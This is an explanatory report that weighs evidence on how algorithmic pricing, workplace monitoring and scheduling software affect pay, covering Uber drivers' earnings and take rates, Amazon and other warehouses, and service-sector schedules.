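Drivers can now see a trip's exact destination and pay before deciding whether to take it, according to a spokesman quoted in Noovo Info's *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne* (2026). But Uber removed passengers' fares from British drivers' weekly statements, and it forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid. Around the end of 2024 it began telling drivers its average share for the week, but still not its share of each trip.

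### Hourly pay in Britain

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford. Data protection law lets people in Britain and the EU demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. With the help of Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes such requests for gig workers, 258 drivers gave the researchers the data Uber had sent them. The files covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

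Hourly pay depends heavily on which hours count. Uber counts only engaged time, which runs from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal had also counted the time drivers spend logged in and available for a trip, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. Binns and colleagues calculated pay both ways, adjusting for inflation but not for fuel, insurance or other costs:

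| | Year before the change | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour of engaged time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Implied share of time engaged | 60% | 53% |

The last row follows from the other two and accounts for most of the fall. If drivers had still been engaged 60% of the time, they would have earned about £21.50 an hour after the change. Longer waits explain roughly £2.50 of the £3.14 fall, and lower pay for engaged time explains the other 65p or so. That 65p may partly reflect the choice of price index, because Binns and colleagues used the retail prices index, which usually rises faster than the main measure of consumer prices.

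Why pay fell thus depends mostly on why drivers waited longer. Drivers who helped to design the study blamed recruitment, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers. When more drivers share the same number of trips, each waits longer, whatever formula sets their pay. Cutting pay, however, should by itself shorten waits, as in Fisher's model.

The other possibility is that hourly pay fell because demand did. Binns and colleagues report that passengers paid more after the change, and higher fares put some passengers off. The new system would then have reduced hourly pay by raising fares rather than by estimating how little drivers would accept. Real hourly pay had been roughly flat since 2016, so the year before the change may also have been unusually good for drivers. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the new system from the effects of changes in demand, traffic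 and the number of drivers.

The study relied on volunteers, which adds to the uncertainty. The 258 drivers were about as old as Uber drivers in general, or slightly younger, but they were a tiny part of a workforce of about 100,000. The study used only data that Uber released after October 2023, when the new system was already in place. Drivers whose pay had fallen had more reason to ask for their records, so the sample may exaggerate the fall.

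Uber replied, in a statement to the British trade publication TaxiPoint, that it did not recognise the figures and that its UK drivers had taken home more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025. This does not help settle the matter, because total pay could rise while hourly pay fell if people drove more hours.

### Winners, losers and predictability

Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues seem not to have adjusted these amounts for inflation, since they describe the drop as larger than the one across all drivers. People who joined after the change earned more than established drivers, which raised the overall average.

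Binns and colleagues also conclude that inequality between drivers grew. They split the 114 drivers into those whose pay had risen and those whose pay had fallen, and showed that the two groups earned similar amounts before the change and different amounts after it. But any workforce split this way would show the same pattern, because in any year some people earn more than the year before and others earn less. A better test would compare how widely pay was spread among the same drivers in each year.

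The evidence that pay became unpredictable is also weaker than it first appears. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as its length and the time of day. A model trained on 2022 trips could not predict pay in 2023 at all, which suggests that drivers' past experience had become much less useful. But a model trained on 2017 trips explained 79% of the variation in pay in 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips explained 83% in 2024. These older models should have failed too if pay had stopped following the old patterns altogether.

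A 2026 report by the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, nevertheless cites the study as evidence that predictability "collapsed", and also includes testimony from 11 workers. Models trained on trips from 2023 worked well on trips from 2024, so drivers could probably learn the new patterns eventually. Until they did, they risked working at the wrong hours or accepting the wrong trips.

### The Amsterdam lawsuit

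In September 2026, drivers' complaints about the new system led to a collective action against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court, near the company's European headquarters. The foundation WIE (Worker Info Exchange) International sued on behalf of drivers in Britain and six EU countries. It argues that Uber breaks European data protection law by letting software decide, without human involvement, what each trip pays and who gets it. It also says Uber had no right to train the software on drivers' personal data. The foundation wants Uber to stop these practices and compensate drivers. Innsworth Capital, a firm that finances lawsuits, is paying for the case, according to Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber's algorithmic pay systems*.

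WIE International hired the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses from trip records obtained through data requests. The preliminary results appear in the court's summary of the claim, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. In Oxera's data, 66.7% of British drivers lost income, on average £5,337 a year, and 48% of Dutch drivers did, on average €7,508 a year. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that these drivers' real hourly pay fell by £3.44 in Britain and €7.15 in the Netherlands.

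These averages leave out drivers who did not lose income. If half of all drivers gained £5,000 a year and half lost £5,000, the average loss among those who lost would be £5,000, even though drivers as a group lost nothing. More than half of the Dutch drivers in Oxera's data did not lose income, so its figures do not establish that average pay fell in the Netherlands. That may not matter much in court, where a driver who lost money can have a claim even if others gained. But working out whether Uber pushed pay down in general requires counting the gains as well.

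Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations, and the court has yet to test them. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority separately fined Uber €824.99 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically without properly informing them. That decision, which Uber said it would appeal, was not about pay.

### Uber's share of the fare

Before the change, Uber took the same percentage of every British fare. Afterwards its take rate varied from trip to trip, sometimes exceeding 50% and sometimes falling below zero, when Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Binns and colleagues found that the median take rate rose from 25% to 29%, while the mean stayed at 25%. The unchanged mean supports Uber's statement that its average cut has been stable.

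Uber's share of total fares can rise even if its average take rate stays the same. Suppose it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. Its average rate is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 in fares, or 34%. At a flat 25%, it would have kept £12.50.

Binns and colleagues found larger cuts on trips with higher fares. In the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers* (2025), Binns goes further, saying that drivers earn less per minute when customers pay more. The study's evidence for this comes from grouping trips by the size of Uber's cut. Trips with a large cut tend to have unusually high fares, unusually low pay, or both, so the pattern would appear even if drivers' pay were unrelated to passengers' fares.

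Uber's income from each hour of a driver's work rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. The new system is unlikely to account for all of that rise. Uber still took 20% of fares in 2020, and going from 20% to 25% of the same fares would raise its income by a quarter. Binns and colleagues also do not mention adjusting these amounts for inflation, which was high between the two periods. They could not compare take rates with those of the year just before the change, because Uber's data for that year did not include what passengers had paid.

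### Two ways to calculate a take rate

Some of the disagreement comes from how each side calculates Uber's take rate, the share of the fare it keeps. Binns and colleagues count everything in the full fare that the driver doesn't receive. In the weekly averages it gives drivers, Uber subtracts passengers' discounts and third-party fees, such as London's congestion charge, from its share. If a fare is £20 and the driver gets £14, Binns and colleagues would put the take rate at 30%. If £2 of the other £6 went on a discount and £1 on a fee, Uber would count only the remaining £3, or 15% of the fare.

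Binns and colleagues defend their method by arguing that Uber chooses to offer the discounts, and that repaying a driver's congestion charge is not pay. Uber's method is better for estimating what the company earns from a trip, but a driver who wants to know how much of the passenger's money reaches drivers needs the method Binns and colleagues use. Neither method measures Uber's profit, which also depends on staff, technology and other costs.

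The disagreement is larger in the United States. Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, set out the case against Uber in *How Uber Became A Cash-Generating Machine*, which the school featured in *Uber's Upfront Pricing System* (2025). He analysed one driver's trips, more than 24,000 of them according to GigU's *The Algorithm Scandal Behind Uber's $4+ Billion Cash Grab*, and found that Uber's take rate rose from about 32% before upfront pricing to 42%. The National Employment Law Project, a campaign group, publicised the result in *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025). The group also reproduces a receipt for a trip on which the passenger paid $72.75 and the driver received $24.82.

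Receipts like that one show what can happen on a trip, but campaigners have an incentive to pick the worst. Sherman's long series is better evidence, though the take rate on one driver's trips could also rise because the driver began taking different kinds of trips. In 2026 he published a second study, covering about 50,000 trips by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa over nine years. According to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*, the gap between fares and pay began to widen in 2019, when Uber cut drivers' pay, and grew sharply after upfront pricing arrived in 2022. Upfront pricing therefore cannot explain the whole increase.

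Uber disputes these figures and told The Rideshare Guy that it kept an average of 21% of each fare in the third quarter of 2025. Both sides' numbers could be accurate, because in the United States Uber pays for commercial trip insurance out of the gap between the fare and the driver's pay. If a passenger pays $20 and the driver gets $11.60, the gap is $8.40, or 42% of the fare. If insurance, taxes and similar costs took half of that gap, Uber would be left with 21%.

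Rising insurance costs could also increase Uber's take rate without any gain to the company. Lyft's accounts are consistent with this explanation. Horan (2025), in *Can Uber Ever Deliver?*, calculates that Lyft's share of customers' payments rose from 32% to 36% in 2024, while drivers' receipts per trip fell by 6%. Horan, a longstanding critic of Uber, regards this as money moving from workers to shareholders, but higher insurance costs could also explain a rise at both companies. Distinguishing between the explanations would require data on each company's fares, driver pay and insurance costs per trip. Researchers using Fisher's method to estimate Uber's power would also mistake a rise in insurance costs for an increase in power if they left those costs out.

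Drivers in Seattle have guaranteed minimum pay. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025), published by a drivers' union, uses tax data covering 1.4 million trips to estimate that Uber's take per trip rose from $4.69 in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024, when its share averaged 35%. Uber blames Seattle's high fares on the pay rules, while the union blames Uber's share. Because the minimum limits how much of the increase in Uber's take can have come from cutting drivers' pay, much of it probably came from charging passengers more.

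The evidence that Uber's share of fares rose is stronger than the evidence that the new system lowered hourly pay. Each trip record contains both the fare and the driver's pay, so changes in waiting time don't distort the measurement of Uber's share, and records from several cities show an increase. But the drivers who volunteered their records may have had unusual trips, and it is unclear how much of the increase Uber kept after its costs.

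### Whether Uber tailors offers to individual drivers

Sherman has argued that Uber now needs to pay only the least that any driver will accept for a trip. That would be bad for drivers, but it does not require personalised pay. If a platform offers a trip to one driver for $10, then to the next for $11, and keeps raising the offer until someone accepts, it will get the trip done cheaply without knowing anything about the drivers. Drivers will also see different offers for the same trip, only because the platform asked them at different times.

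Uber's statements are hard to reconcile. In its 2023 denial, reported by Michigan Public, Uber also said it did not use a driver's prior trip history to calculate fares. Binns and colleagues quote its chief executive telling investors in February 2024 that Uber was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". He described directing trips to drivers according to their preferences and behaviour. Uber might use behaviour only to decide who receives a trip, which would fit the denial, but his mention of price suggests that behaviour may also affect the price offered. His remark is not evidence of how much offers differ between drivers.

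In the British records, drivers whose hourly pay held up or rose after the change tended to accept more of their trip offers than drivers whose pay fell. Some drivers suspect that Uber sends fewer trips to people who refuse, and one described feeling forced to accept the next offer after turning down two. Uber denies punishing refusals. In a reply reported in San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*, it said that upfront pricing lets drivers decide which trips are worth their time, and dismissed an American campaign report as based on an unrepresentative sample.

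This clue has other possible explanations. Drivers who accept more trips may spend less time waiting, and drivers who receive better offers have less reason to refuse. The result also contradicts the simplest theory of personalised pay, in which a platform learns from refusals and offers less to drivers who accept readily. The platform could still be paying those drivers less per trip while keeping them busier, which hourly earnings alone would not reveal.

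Side-by-side comparisons of two phones have a different weakness. The two brothers in the video described by WFDD saw nearly identical jobs, but a small difference in pickup point or timing could change the price. Uber has raised a similar objection to comparisons of passenger fares. A 2026 letter from Senator Lee's office cites a Consumer Reports investigation in which people who requested the same trip moments apart received sharply different prices. Uber replied in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that these were different trips, priced under changing conditions, and that personalisation played no part. It could say the same about almost any comparison that drivers make themselves.

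Uber's record of every offer, including those drivers refused, would come much closer to settling whether the company personalises pay. Researchers could compare the offers different drivers saw for the same trip, allowing for the order of the offers and each driver's distance from the passenger. Changes in demand, the number of drivers and insurance costs could hardly explain any remaining difference. If drivers who had rarely refused trips consistently saw lower offers, that would be strong evidence of personalised pay.

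Most of the records drivers can obtain cover only completed trips, and these are a poor substitute for records of every offer. Suppose two drivers each receive offers of $8, $10, $12 and $14. One accepts all four and averages $11 a trip, while the other accepts only the last two and averages $13. In the trip records, the second driver appears to get better offers, although both received the same ones.

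Researchers would also need refusal rates from before the new system began. A driver who refuses more trips afterwards may be reacting to worse offers, so a later refusal rate could be a result of the pay system rather than something it used to set pay. They would also need to know which drivers never saw a trip, since Uber can favour some drivers through the trips it sends them.

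## Monitoring, turnover and pay in warehouses

Warehouse workers usually know their hourly wage before a shift starts, so software does not change their pay from task to task as it can for drivers, but it can record how fast each person works and flag those who fall behind. If closer monitoring removes a reason to pay well, employers that track workers this way should be able to pay less. The best study of pay and effort in warehouses comes from a firm that did not systematically track individuals, and researchers do not seem to have measured how tracking affects pay at Amazon, where it is best documented.

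### How Amazon tracks warehouse work

At an Amazon fulfilment centre, where staff store, pick and pack goods, workers start by scanning their badge at a workstation. The system then logs each item and shelf they scan and the time between scans. It uses these records to calculate a "rate", the number of tasks completed per hour, which managers can follow live on a laptop. *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, which draws on 16 interviews and two years of research in workers' online forums, reports that people who do not "make rate" can be disciplined and eventually dismissed. Forum posts put the standard for a newly hired picker at over 200 items an hour, and at 420 in peak season. California and New York have passed laws on warehouse quotas.

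Amazon also measures idle time, which it used to call "time off task". *Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023) defines it as time on the clock when a worker is not scanning items. This is an imperfect measure of effort, because restocking a station or clearing empty boxes involves no scanning. One worker who trained others had to enter a code by hand to avoid appearing idle.

Such mistakes affect pay as well as fairness, because people have less reason to work hard if they may lose the job anyway. In the effort model, where effort costs a worker $2 an hour, an employer that catches every slacker must pay a premium of $2 an hour. If it also wrongly dismissed one hard-working employee in five, it would have to pay $2.50.

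These descriptions come from workers, not from Amazon's disciplinary records. According to Gutelius and Pinto, Amazon's executives promote the company's technology for its convenience to customers. Workers disagree about what the monitoring is for. Of the 1,484 frontline warehouse workers who answered Gutelius and Pinto's survey in 2023, 45% thought Amazon used it mainly to control or discipline people, and 36% thought Amazon used it mainly to develop workers' skills.

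Amazon seems to monitor workers more closely than its rivals do. In the same survey, 77% of Amazon workers said the technology could detect whether they were actively working always or most of the time, compared with 47% in a separate survey of warehouse workers in general. Amazon employs an estimated 29% of American warehouse workers, so the second survey probably included many of its staff and the comparison probably understates the difference. About 41% of the Amazon workers felt pressure to work faster always or most of the time, and 44% said they could not take breaks when they needed to. Gutelius and Pinto recruited people through Facebook advertisements, which may have attracted those with stronger opinions.

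If workers could easily choose between employers, harder jobs would have to pay more. In *At the Mercy of the Market*, Kowalski, Pinto and colleagues (2025) surveyed 401 warehouse workers across the industry, who earned $19.64 an hour on average. Those who filled online orders for households had more demanding and less safe jobs than those who supplied shops and other businesses, but their pay was not significantly higher. We would expect this if employers had monopsony power, because they would not have to raise pay much to make up for unpleasant work. Closer monitoring might also have reduced the efficiency-wage premium, or the sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference in pay.

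### What a raise did at another firm

Emanuel and Harrington (2025), in *The Payoffs of Higher Pay*, studied the warehouses of an unnamed Fortune 500 company that introduced a minimum base wage of $15 an hour during the pandemic. About half the warehouses already paid at least that much, while the others had to raise pay by 50 cents to $2. Head office did not consult regional managers, so the size of each raise depended on how far the old wage was below $15, not on local staffing problems. Emanuel and Harrington could therefore estimate the effect of higher pay by comparing warehouses that had to give larger and smaller raises.

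A $1 raise, or 5.5% of average pay, cut monthly departures from 8.4 to 4.3 per 100 workers. It also reduced unexcused absence by 18.6% and increased boxes moved per hour worked by 5.7%. Departures fell because fewer people quit, while dismissals did not change.

Departures fell by 48%. Dividing this by the 5.5% raise gives 8.7, which Emanuel and Harrington describe as a short-run η of around nine. This number covers only departures, but a raise should also attract recruits, since a worker who leaves one firm often joins another. They had no data on recruitment, so to calculate the markdown they assume that recruitment responds to pay as strongly as departures do, which doubles η to 17.4. The basic rule then gives a markdown of about 5% of marginal revenue product, compared with about 10% if η were 8.7.

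Both values of η are far above 1.9, the median in the research that Caldwell and colleagues reviewed. Warehouses tend to cluster around transport hubs, and this firm employed only about 2% of the warehouse workers in its areas, so its staff had many similar jobs to choose from. Where such jobs were scarcer, the raise had less effect on departures.

The estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.7 runs from 1.7 to 15.7, which implies a markdown between 3% and 23%. One of the firm's warehouses had raised pay from $16 to $18 before the pandemic, and the response there implied an η of 6.44 and a markdown of 13%.

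Even so, the firm had little to gain from using this power, because output rose with pay. Before the raise, an average hour of work cost $18.02 in wages and moved 6.80 boxes, or $2.65 a box. After a $1 raise, it cost $19.02 and moved 7.19 boxes, which is still $2.65 a box. Emanuel and Harrington add this effect to the markdown rule:

wage = (η + productivity response) / (1 + η) × marginal revenue product

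The productivity response is the percentage by which output per hour rises when pay goes up by one percent. The basic rule assumes it is zero. At this firm it was 1.02, enough to eliminate the markdown. The firm also spent $1,950 on recruiting and training each new worker, so it saved money when fewer people left.

The productivity finding is less certain than the one on departures. When Emanuel and Harrington randomly reshuffled the raises among the warehouses, 12% of the shuffles produced a productivity effect at least as large as the real one, compared with 4% for departures. The company's finance team also left productivity out of its calculations. A firm that overlooks the benefits of higher pay may mark wages down even if doing so brings no extra profit.

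### If the firm had tracked each worker

The firm neither rewarded nor systematically tracked individual output, partly because a worker who retrieves boxes quickly but knocks other boxes out of place slows down coworkers. Emanuel and Harrington suggest that higher pay may have less effect at firms that monitor more closely, but they did not test this.

Their formula can still indicate how large the effect on wages might be. The table, inferred from the model, shows the most profitable wage, as a share of marginal revenue product, if tracking made output less responsive to pay and left η unchanged.

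| | 1% raise adds 1% to output | 1% raise adds 0.5% | 1% raise adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| η of 17.4 (main estimate) | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| η of 6.44 (single warehouse) | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| η of 2 (near the median in other research) | 100% | 83% | 67% |

If η is 17.4, tracking could widen the markdown by at most about 5% of marginal revenue product, because workers would leave for other warehouses if the firm cut pay much further. If η is 2, it could widen the markdown by a third of marginal revenue product. If tracking also made an hour of work more productive, pay in dollars would fall by less and might rise.

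Tracking would probably not have removed the whole effect of higher pay on output, because only part of it came from people trying harder. About half the fall in absence came from existing workers coming to work more reliably, while much of the rest reflected changes in who joined and stayed. Emanuel and Harrington estimate that workers' greater experience, which tracking cannot replace, could account for 27% of the productivity gain.

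Other software, however, might make experience less valuable. Workers at this firm decided where to store incoming boxes and had to remember the layout. A program that chose the shelf would let new recruits catch up sooner, so the firm would have less reason to pay people to stay, even if the program didn't monitor anyone.

### Amazon, FedEx and UPS

If monitoring lets employers pay less, one might expect companies that monitor more to pay lower wages. *Amazon Drives Low Wages* (Schneider, Weil and colleagues, 2025) compares three large delivery companies using survey answers from 9,180 workers. The Shift Project, a research group that surveys American service workers, collected the answers between 2020 and 2024.

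| | Amazon | FedEx | UPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' average hourly pay | $19 | $25 | $35 |
| Warehouse workers' average hourly pay | $18 | $19 | $23 |
| Drivers who said technology monitored the quality of their work | 75% | 55% | 60% |
| Warehouse workers who said so | 65% | 45% | 30% |

Amazon monitors the most and pays the least, but in the rest of the table more monitoring does not go with lower pay. UPS drivers report slightly more monitoring than FedEx drivers and earn $10 an hour more. They also report twice as much monitoring as UPS warehouse workers and earn $12 an hour more.

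The Teamsters union represents UPS drivers, who start at about $21 an hour and earn nearly $40 after nine years. Amazon drivers start at about $17, so the gap between new drivers is about $4. Comparing only new drivers would understate the difference between the companies, though, because the prospect of higher pay gives UPS drivers a reason to stay that Amazon drivers lack. More than half of the UPS drivers in the survey had been there for at least ten years, while nearly half of Amazon's drivers had been in the job for less than a year.

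Amazon's drivers either work for small delivery companies that follow Amazon's instructions or are contractors who find work through its Flex app and pay for their own vehicles and fuel. An hourly wage from a delivery company is therefore worth more than the same amount from Flex. Subcontracting may lower pay because it makes organising harder for drivers. But FedEx also uses contractors and its drivers earn more, so contracting out does not always bring wages down to Amazon's level.

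The survey included only 279 Amazon drivers, and Schneider and colleagues adjusted the averages only for state and survey date, so differences in age, experience, vehicles and routes could explain part of the gap. Amazon and FedEx warehouse workers make a somewhat better comparison because they do broadly similar work indoors and Amazon employs its warehouse staff directly. Among Amazon's warehouse workers, 60% reported a leaderboard at work, compared with 30% at FedEx, but they earned only about $1 an hour less. They also tended to have more notice of their schedules, which may offset part of the pay difference.

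### What high turnover can mean

*Dead-End Jobs* (2022), a brief by the National Employment Law Project, uses government data to show that warehouse turnover in New Jersey tends to be higher where Amazon is a large employer. In 2020, the five counties where Amazon had roughly half or more of the warehouse jobs lost 124 workers for every 100 jobs, compared with 72 in the four counties without an Amazon warehouse. But those four counties had only about 2,700 warehouse jobs in total, and their individual rates ranged from 38 to 93.

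In Mercer County, turnover was 32% in 2013, the year before Amazon opened a large warehouse there, and averaged 113% from 2014 to 2020. Warehouse employment grew from about 800 to 6,200 over the same period. Any expansion this large would raise turnover somewhat, because new recruits are more likely to leave than longer-serving workers.

Monitoring may contribute to Amazon's turnover. Of 307 people in Gutelius and Pinto's survey who had quit warehouse jobs, 18% gave the workload or pace as their main reason, and another 12% gave injury or ill health caused by the job. But the firm that Emanuel and Harrington studied had annual turnover of 132% without systematically tracking individual workers, so turnover can be this high for other reasons.

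High turnover is also a poor guide to an employer's power over pay. Suppose two warehouses each lose 120 workers a year for every 100 jobs. After a 1% pay cut, the first loses 130 and the second loses 121. Emanuel and Harrington's method gives an η of about 17 at the first and 1.7 at the second. Workers at the first may be leaving for slightly better offers elsewhere, which limits how far the employer can cut pay. Workers at the second may be leaving because the work exhausts them, and would leave at almost any wage the warehouse might pay.

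An employer may also choose to have high turnover. NELP cites David Niekerk, a former human resources executive at Amazon, who told the New York Times that the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, wanted turnover because he feared a stagnant workforce. Niekerk also said that Amazon deliberately limited promotion for hourly staff. A journalist's book quotes Bezos making a similar remark about the threat from an entrenched hourly workforce, but Amazon has denied that he said it. The company attributes much of its turnover to people who come back from time to time to earn extra money. Slow Boring's *Amazon isn't lowering wages*, which is broadly sympathetic to the company, points out that Amazon has not published figures to support this.

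A company with annual turnover of 124% has to replace the equivalent of its whole workforce about every ten months. This is expensive if recruits take months to learn the job or have better offers. Deliberately keeping turnover high therefore makes most sense where software has made the job quick to learn and applicants have few alternatives. In that case, an employer could have both high turnover and strong power to set wages.

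### Whether Amazon raises or lowers local pay

Slow Boring argues that Amazon has to pay well because its warehouse jobs are so hard, and that other employers must then compete with it for staff. Amazon raised its starting wage to $15 an hour in 2018 and later to $18. These raises suggest that workers had alternatives, but Amazon may still have monopsony power, because an employer with that power also has to raise pay to expand.

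Derenoncourt, Noelke and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Spillover Effects from Voluntary Employer Minimum Wages* that when Amazon's pay rose by 10%, advertised pay at other local employers rose by 2.3%, according to NBER's *The Effects of Major Retailers Raising Their Minimum Wages*. This was Slow Boring's main evidence that Amazon lifts pay elsewhere, but the researchers have since disowned the finding because of a flaw in their method involving mean reversion, the tendency of unusually high or low figures to move back towards the average.

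In the revised study, Derenoncourt and Weil (2024) find that company-wide minimum wages raised pay and reduced turnover at the large retailers that adopted them. The policies had a negligible effect on pay at other employers, even those that often exchanged workers with these retailers. Hiring at those employers did not fall either, so they seem to have found other recruits without matching the raise.

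Amazon's arrival in an area could have a different effect from a raise at warehouses it already runs. *The Local Economic Impacts of Amazon* (Cunningham, 2025) compares large American cities that received their first fulfilment centre at different times. Average wages rose by 0.7%, the employment rate by one percentage point, and rents by 1.1%. Wages rose mainly because jobs shifted from retail and wholesale into warehousing and services, so the increase does not mean that existing warehouse workers received a raise. Cunningham also describes a study by Amazon-affiliated researchers that found median household income rose by 1.8% to 2.4% in counties with new Amazon warehouses.

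Other studies find losses for workers. Chava, Oettl and colleagues (2023) estimate that retail workers' income fell by 2.4% in counties where fulfilment centres opened. *How Amazon Shapes Local Labour Markets* (Tramontano, Cirillo and Guarascio, 2025) finds that in Italy both employment and wages per person fell on balance, particularly near Amazon's delivery stations.

These results combine Amazon's effect as an employer with its effect as a competitor to local shops. A shop assistant's income may fall because customers now buy online, even if her employer has no more power over her pay than before. The studies also cannot isolate the effect of monitoring, because the scanners arrived at the same time as thousands of new jobs.

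### A test that would isolate monitoring

A better test would vary monitoring and pay separately within one company. An employer that sets base pay warehouse by warehouse, like the one Emanuel and Harrington studied, could introduce individual tracking at a random half of its warehouses. It could then raise pay by $1 at some of the warehouses in each half.

Suppose the raise halved departures at all the warehouses, but increased output by 5.7% at the untracked ones and only 2% at the tracked ones. Tracking would then have weakened the company's reason to pay well without increasing its monopsony power. If the raise instead reduced departures by only a quarter at the tracked warehouses, η would have fallen there, and the company's monopsony power would have increased.

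Researchers would have to follow wages for several years after the experiment to find out whether the company later used that power. The company would also have to keep setting pay separately at each warehouse. If it set a single company-wide wage, tracking could cause pay to fall behind everywhere, and comparing warehouses would show no difference.

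## Whether scheduling software ties workers to one employer

An employer can make a job worse without cutting the hourly wage by changing when people work. Shops, restaurants and warehouses use software to match staffing to demand, while platforms use it to decide who may log in and who gets the next trip. Workers lose bargaining power if this scheduling stops them from holding a second job, looking for a better one or switching to a rival app, though bad hours also give them a reason to leave.

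### From sales forecasts to shifts

Scheduling software in a shop typically uses past sales to forecast how many customers will come each hour, calculates how many staff are needed and assigns the shifts. Forecasts are often wrong, so managers cancel shifts or send people home when the shop is quiet and call people in when it is busy.

Pickens and Sojourner (2025), in *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes*, model an employer that cannot hire anyone in time for a busy afternoon, so it keeps a "bench" of extra part-timers. A shop that never needs more than 12 people at once might employ 30 so that someone is usually free to come in, but each worker then gets fewer hours.

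Schneider and Harknett (2026), in *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?*, report how common unstable schedules are among American service workers, including some in logistics. Between 2023 and 2025, 59% regularly got their schedules less than two weeks ahead. In the month before the survey, 63% had the timing of a shift changed, 26% worked an on-call shift and 15% had a shift cancelled. Managers can also do all of this with a paper rota, so the figures don't measure how much of the instability comes from software.

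### Second jobs and job searches

A cashier with 20 hours a week at one shop can respond to a pay cut by moving some of those hours to another shop, much as a driver can switch between apps. She cannot do this if she learns her shifts only three days ahead, because the second shop needs to know when she is free. If the first shop also expects her to keep another 15 hours open in case it calls her in, it controls 35 hours of her week but pays her for only 20 of them.

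Suppose a 1% pay cut would cost the shop 1.2% of its hours because people quit and another 0.8% because people work more at their second jobs. η is then 2. If unpredictable schedules made second jobs impossible, η would fall to 1.2. The shop would gain monopsony power, and its most profitable wage for work that brings in $24 an hour would fall from $16 to about $13.10.

Interviews with young Black adults in *Expanding the employment quality framework* (2026) support part of this account. Some who worked in fast food and shops got their schedules the night before a shift or the same day, which made other paid work hard to plan. But they had too few hours to live on, so many took extra jobs anyway, and some quit without having another job. The interviews cannot establish which response is more common.

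### The same wage for worse hours

*Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (Mas and Pallais, 2016) gives the best estimate of how much pay workers would give up to avoid bad hours. Mas and Pallais ran an experiment while recruiting for a real call centre in 68 American metropolitan areas. About 7,000 applicants each chose between two job descriptions, usually a nine-to-five weekday job and one of several alternatives. The pay gap between the two varied at random, up to $5 an hour. In one alternative, the employer set the schedule a week ahead and could include evenings and weekends. The average applicant would have given up 20% of pay, or $3.41 of an hourly wage of about $17, to avoid this arrangement.

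A hypothetical shop must by law pay at least $17 an hour. It switches from fixed weekday hours to schedules that follow customer demand, which raises the marginal revenue product of labor from $21 to $24 an hour. In this example, every worker dislikes the new hours as much as the average applicant in Mas and Pallais's study, and the shop loses 2% of its workers when the job's value to them falls by 1%.

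| | Fixed weekday hours | Hours set by the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $17 | $17 |
| Weekday wage that workers would like equally well | $17 | $13.59 |
| Marginal revenue product | $21 | $24 |
| Markdown | $4 | $7 |
| Workers | 100 | 64 |
| Employer's profit per hour | $400 | $447 |
| η | 2 | 2.5 |

Payroll records would show no change, although the job has become 20% less valuable to workers. The new schedule leaves each worker worse off by the equivalent of $3.41 an hour and brings in only $3 more, but the shop still gains. It would do better to keep weekday hours and cut pay to $14, which would earn it about $475. The law forbids that pay cut, so the shop imposes worse hours instead.

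The markdown widens, but the shop has not gained monopsony power. η rises because a 1% pay cut is still 17 cents, which matters more now that the job is worth less to workers. The example also assumes that other employers keep regular hours. If every shop in town adopted the same schedules, many of the 36 workers who left would have no better job to go to.

Software may not be responsible for the whole $3.41. Applicants wanted just as much extra pay for a job with fixed weekly hours that could include evenings and weekends. A pilot that offered two weeks' notice instead of one had similar results. Mas and Pallais conclude that people mainly disliked working evenings and weekends, not the unpredictability. On this evidence, workers would mind software that moved them to evenings and weekends far more than software that gave them less notice of the same shifts.

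That conclusion may not hold for shop workers. The call-centre job guaranteed 40 hours a week, so an unpredictable schedule did not put the applicant's income at risk, whereas a part-time shop worker loses a day's pay when a shift is cancelled.

### Whether bad schedules make people leave

Choper, Schneider and Harknett (2019), in *Uncertain Time*, followed 1,725 hourly workers at large American shop and restaurant chains for about seven months, during which 30% left their jobs. After adjusting for pay, hours, length of service and other differences, they estimated that 41% of workers who had recently had a shift cancelled would leave, compared with 27% of other workers. Turnover was 37% among workers who got three days' notice or less of their schedules and 24% among those who got two weeks or more.

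Some of this may have other causes. A manager who cancels shifts may treat staff badly in other ways, and employers sometimes cut a worker's hours to zero so that the worker will quit. The published version, Choper, Schneider and Harknett (2022), also reports a narrower result, with a strong link only among the third or so of workers whose schedules are relatively unstable.

Evidence from nursing makes it more likely that volatile schedules cause workers to quit. Bergman, David and Song (2021) used records from a large agency that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, employed about 3,100 nurses in 36 states to visit patients at home. When a nurse takes time off, the agency has to rearrange colleagues' schedules for reasons unrelated to whether those colleagues want to leave. Nurses whose schedules became more volatile in this way were substantially more likely to quit.

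These findings count against the idea that unstable hours simply trap people. But, as in warehouses, high turnover need not mean a high η. The people who remain may also be those with the fewest alternatives. In the 2019 version of the study by Choper and colleagues, workers who left because of their schedules earned $154 a week less at the follow-up than those who stayed, counting the jobless as earning nothing. Workers who expect such a loss might tolerate a lot before leaving.

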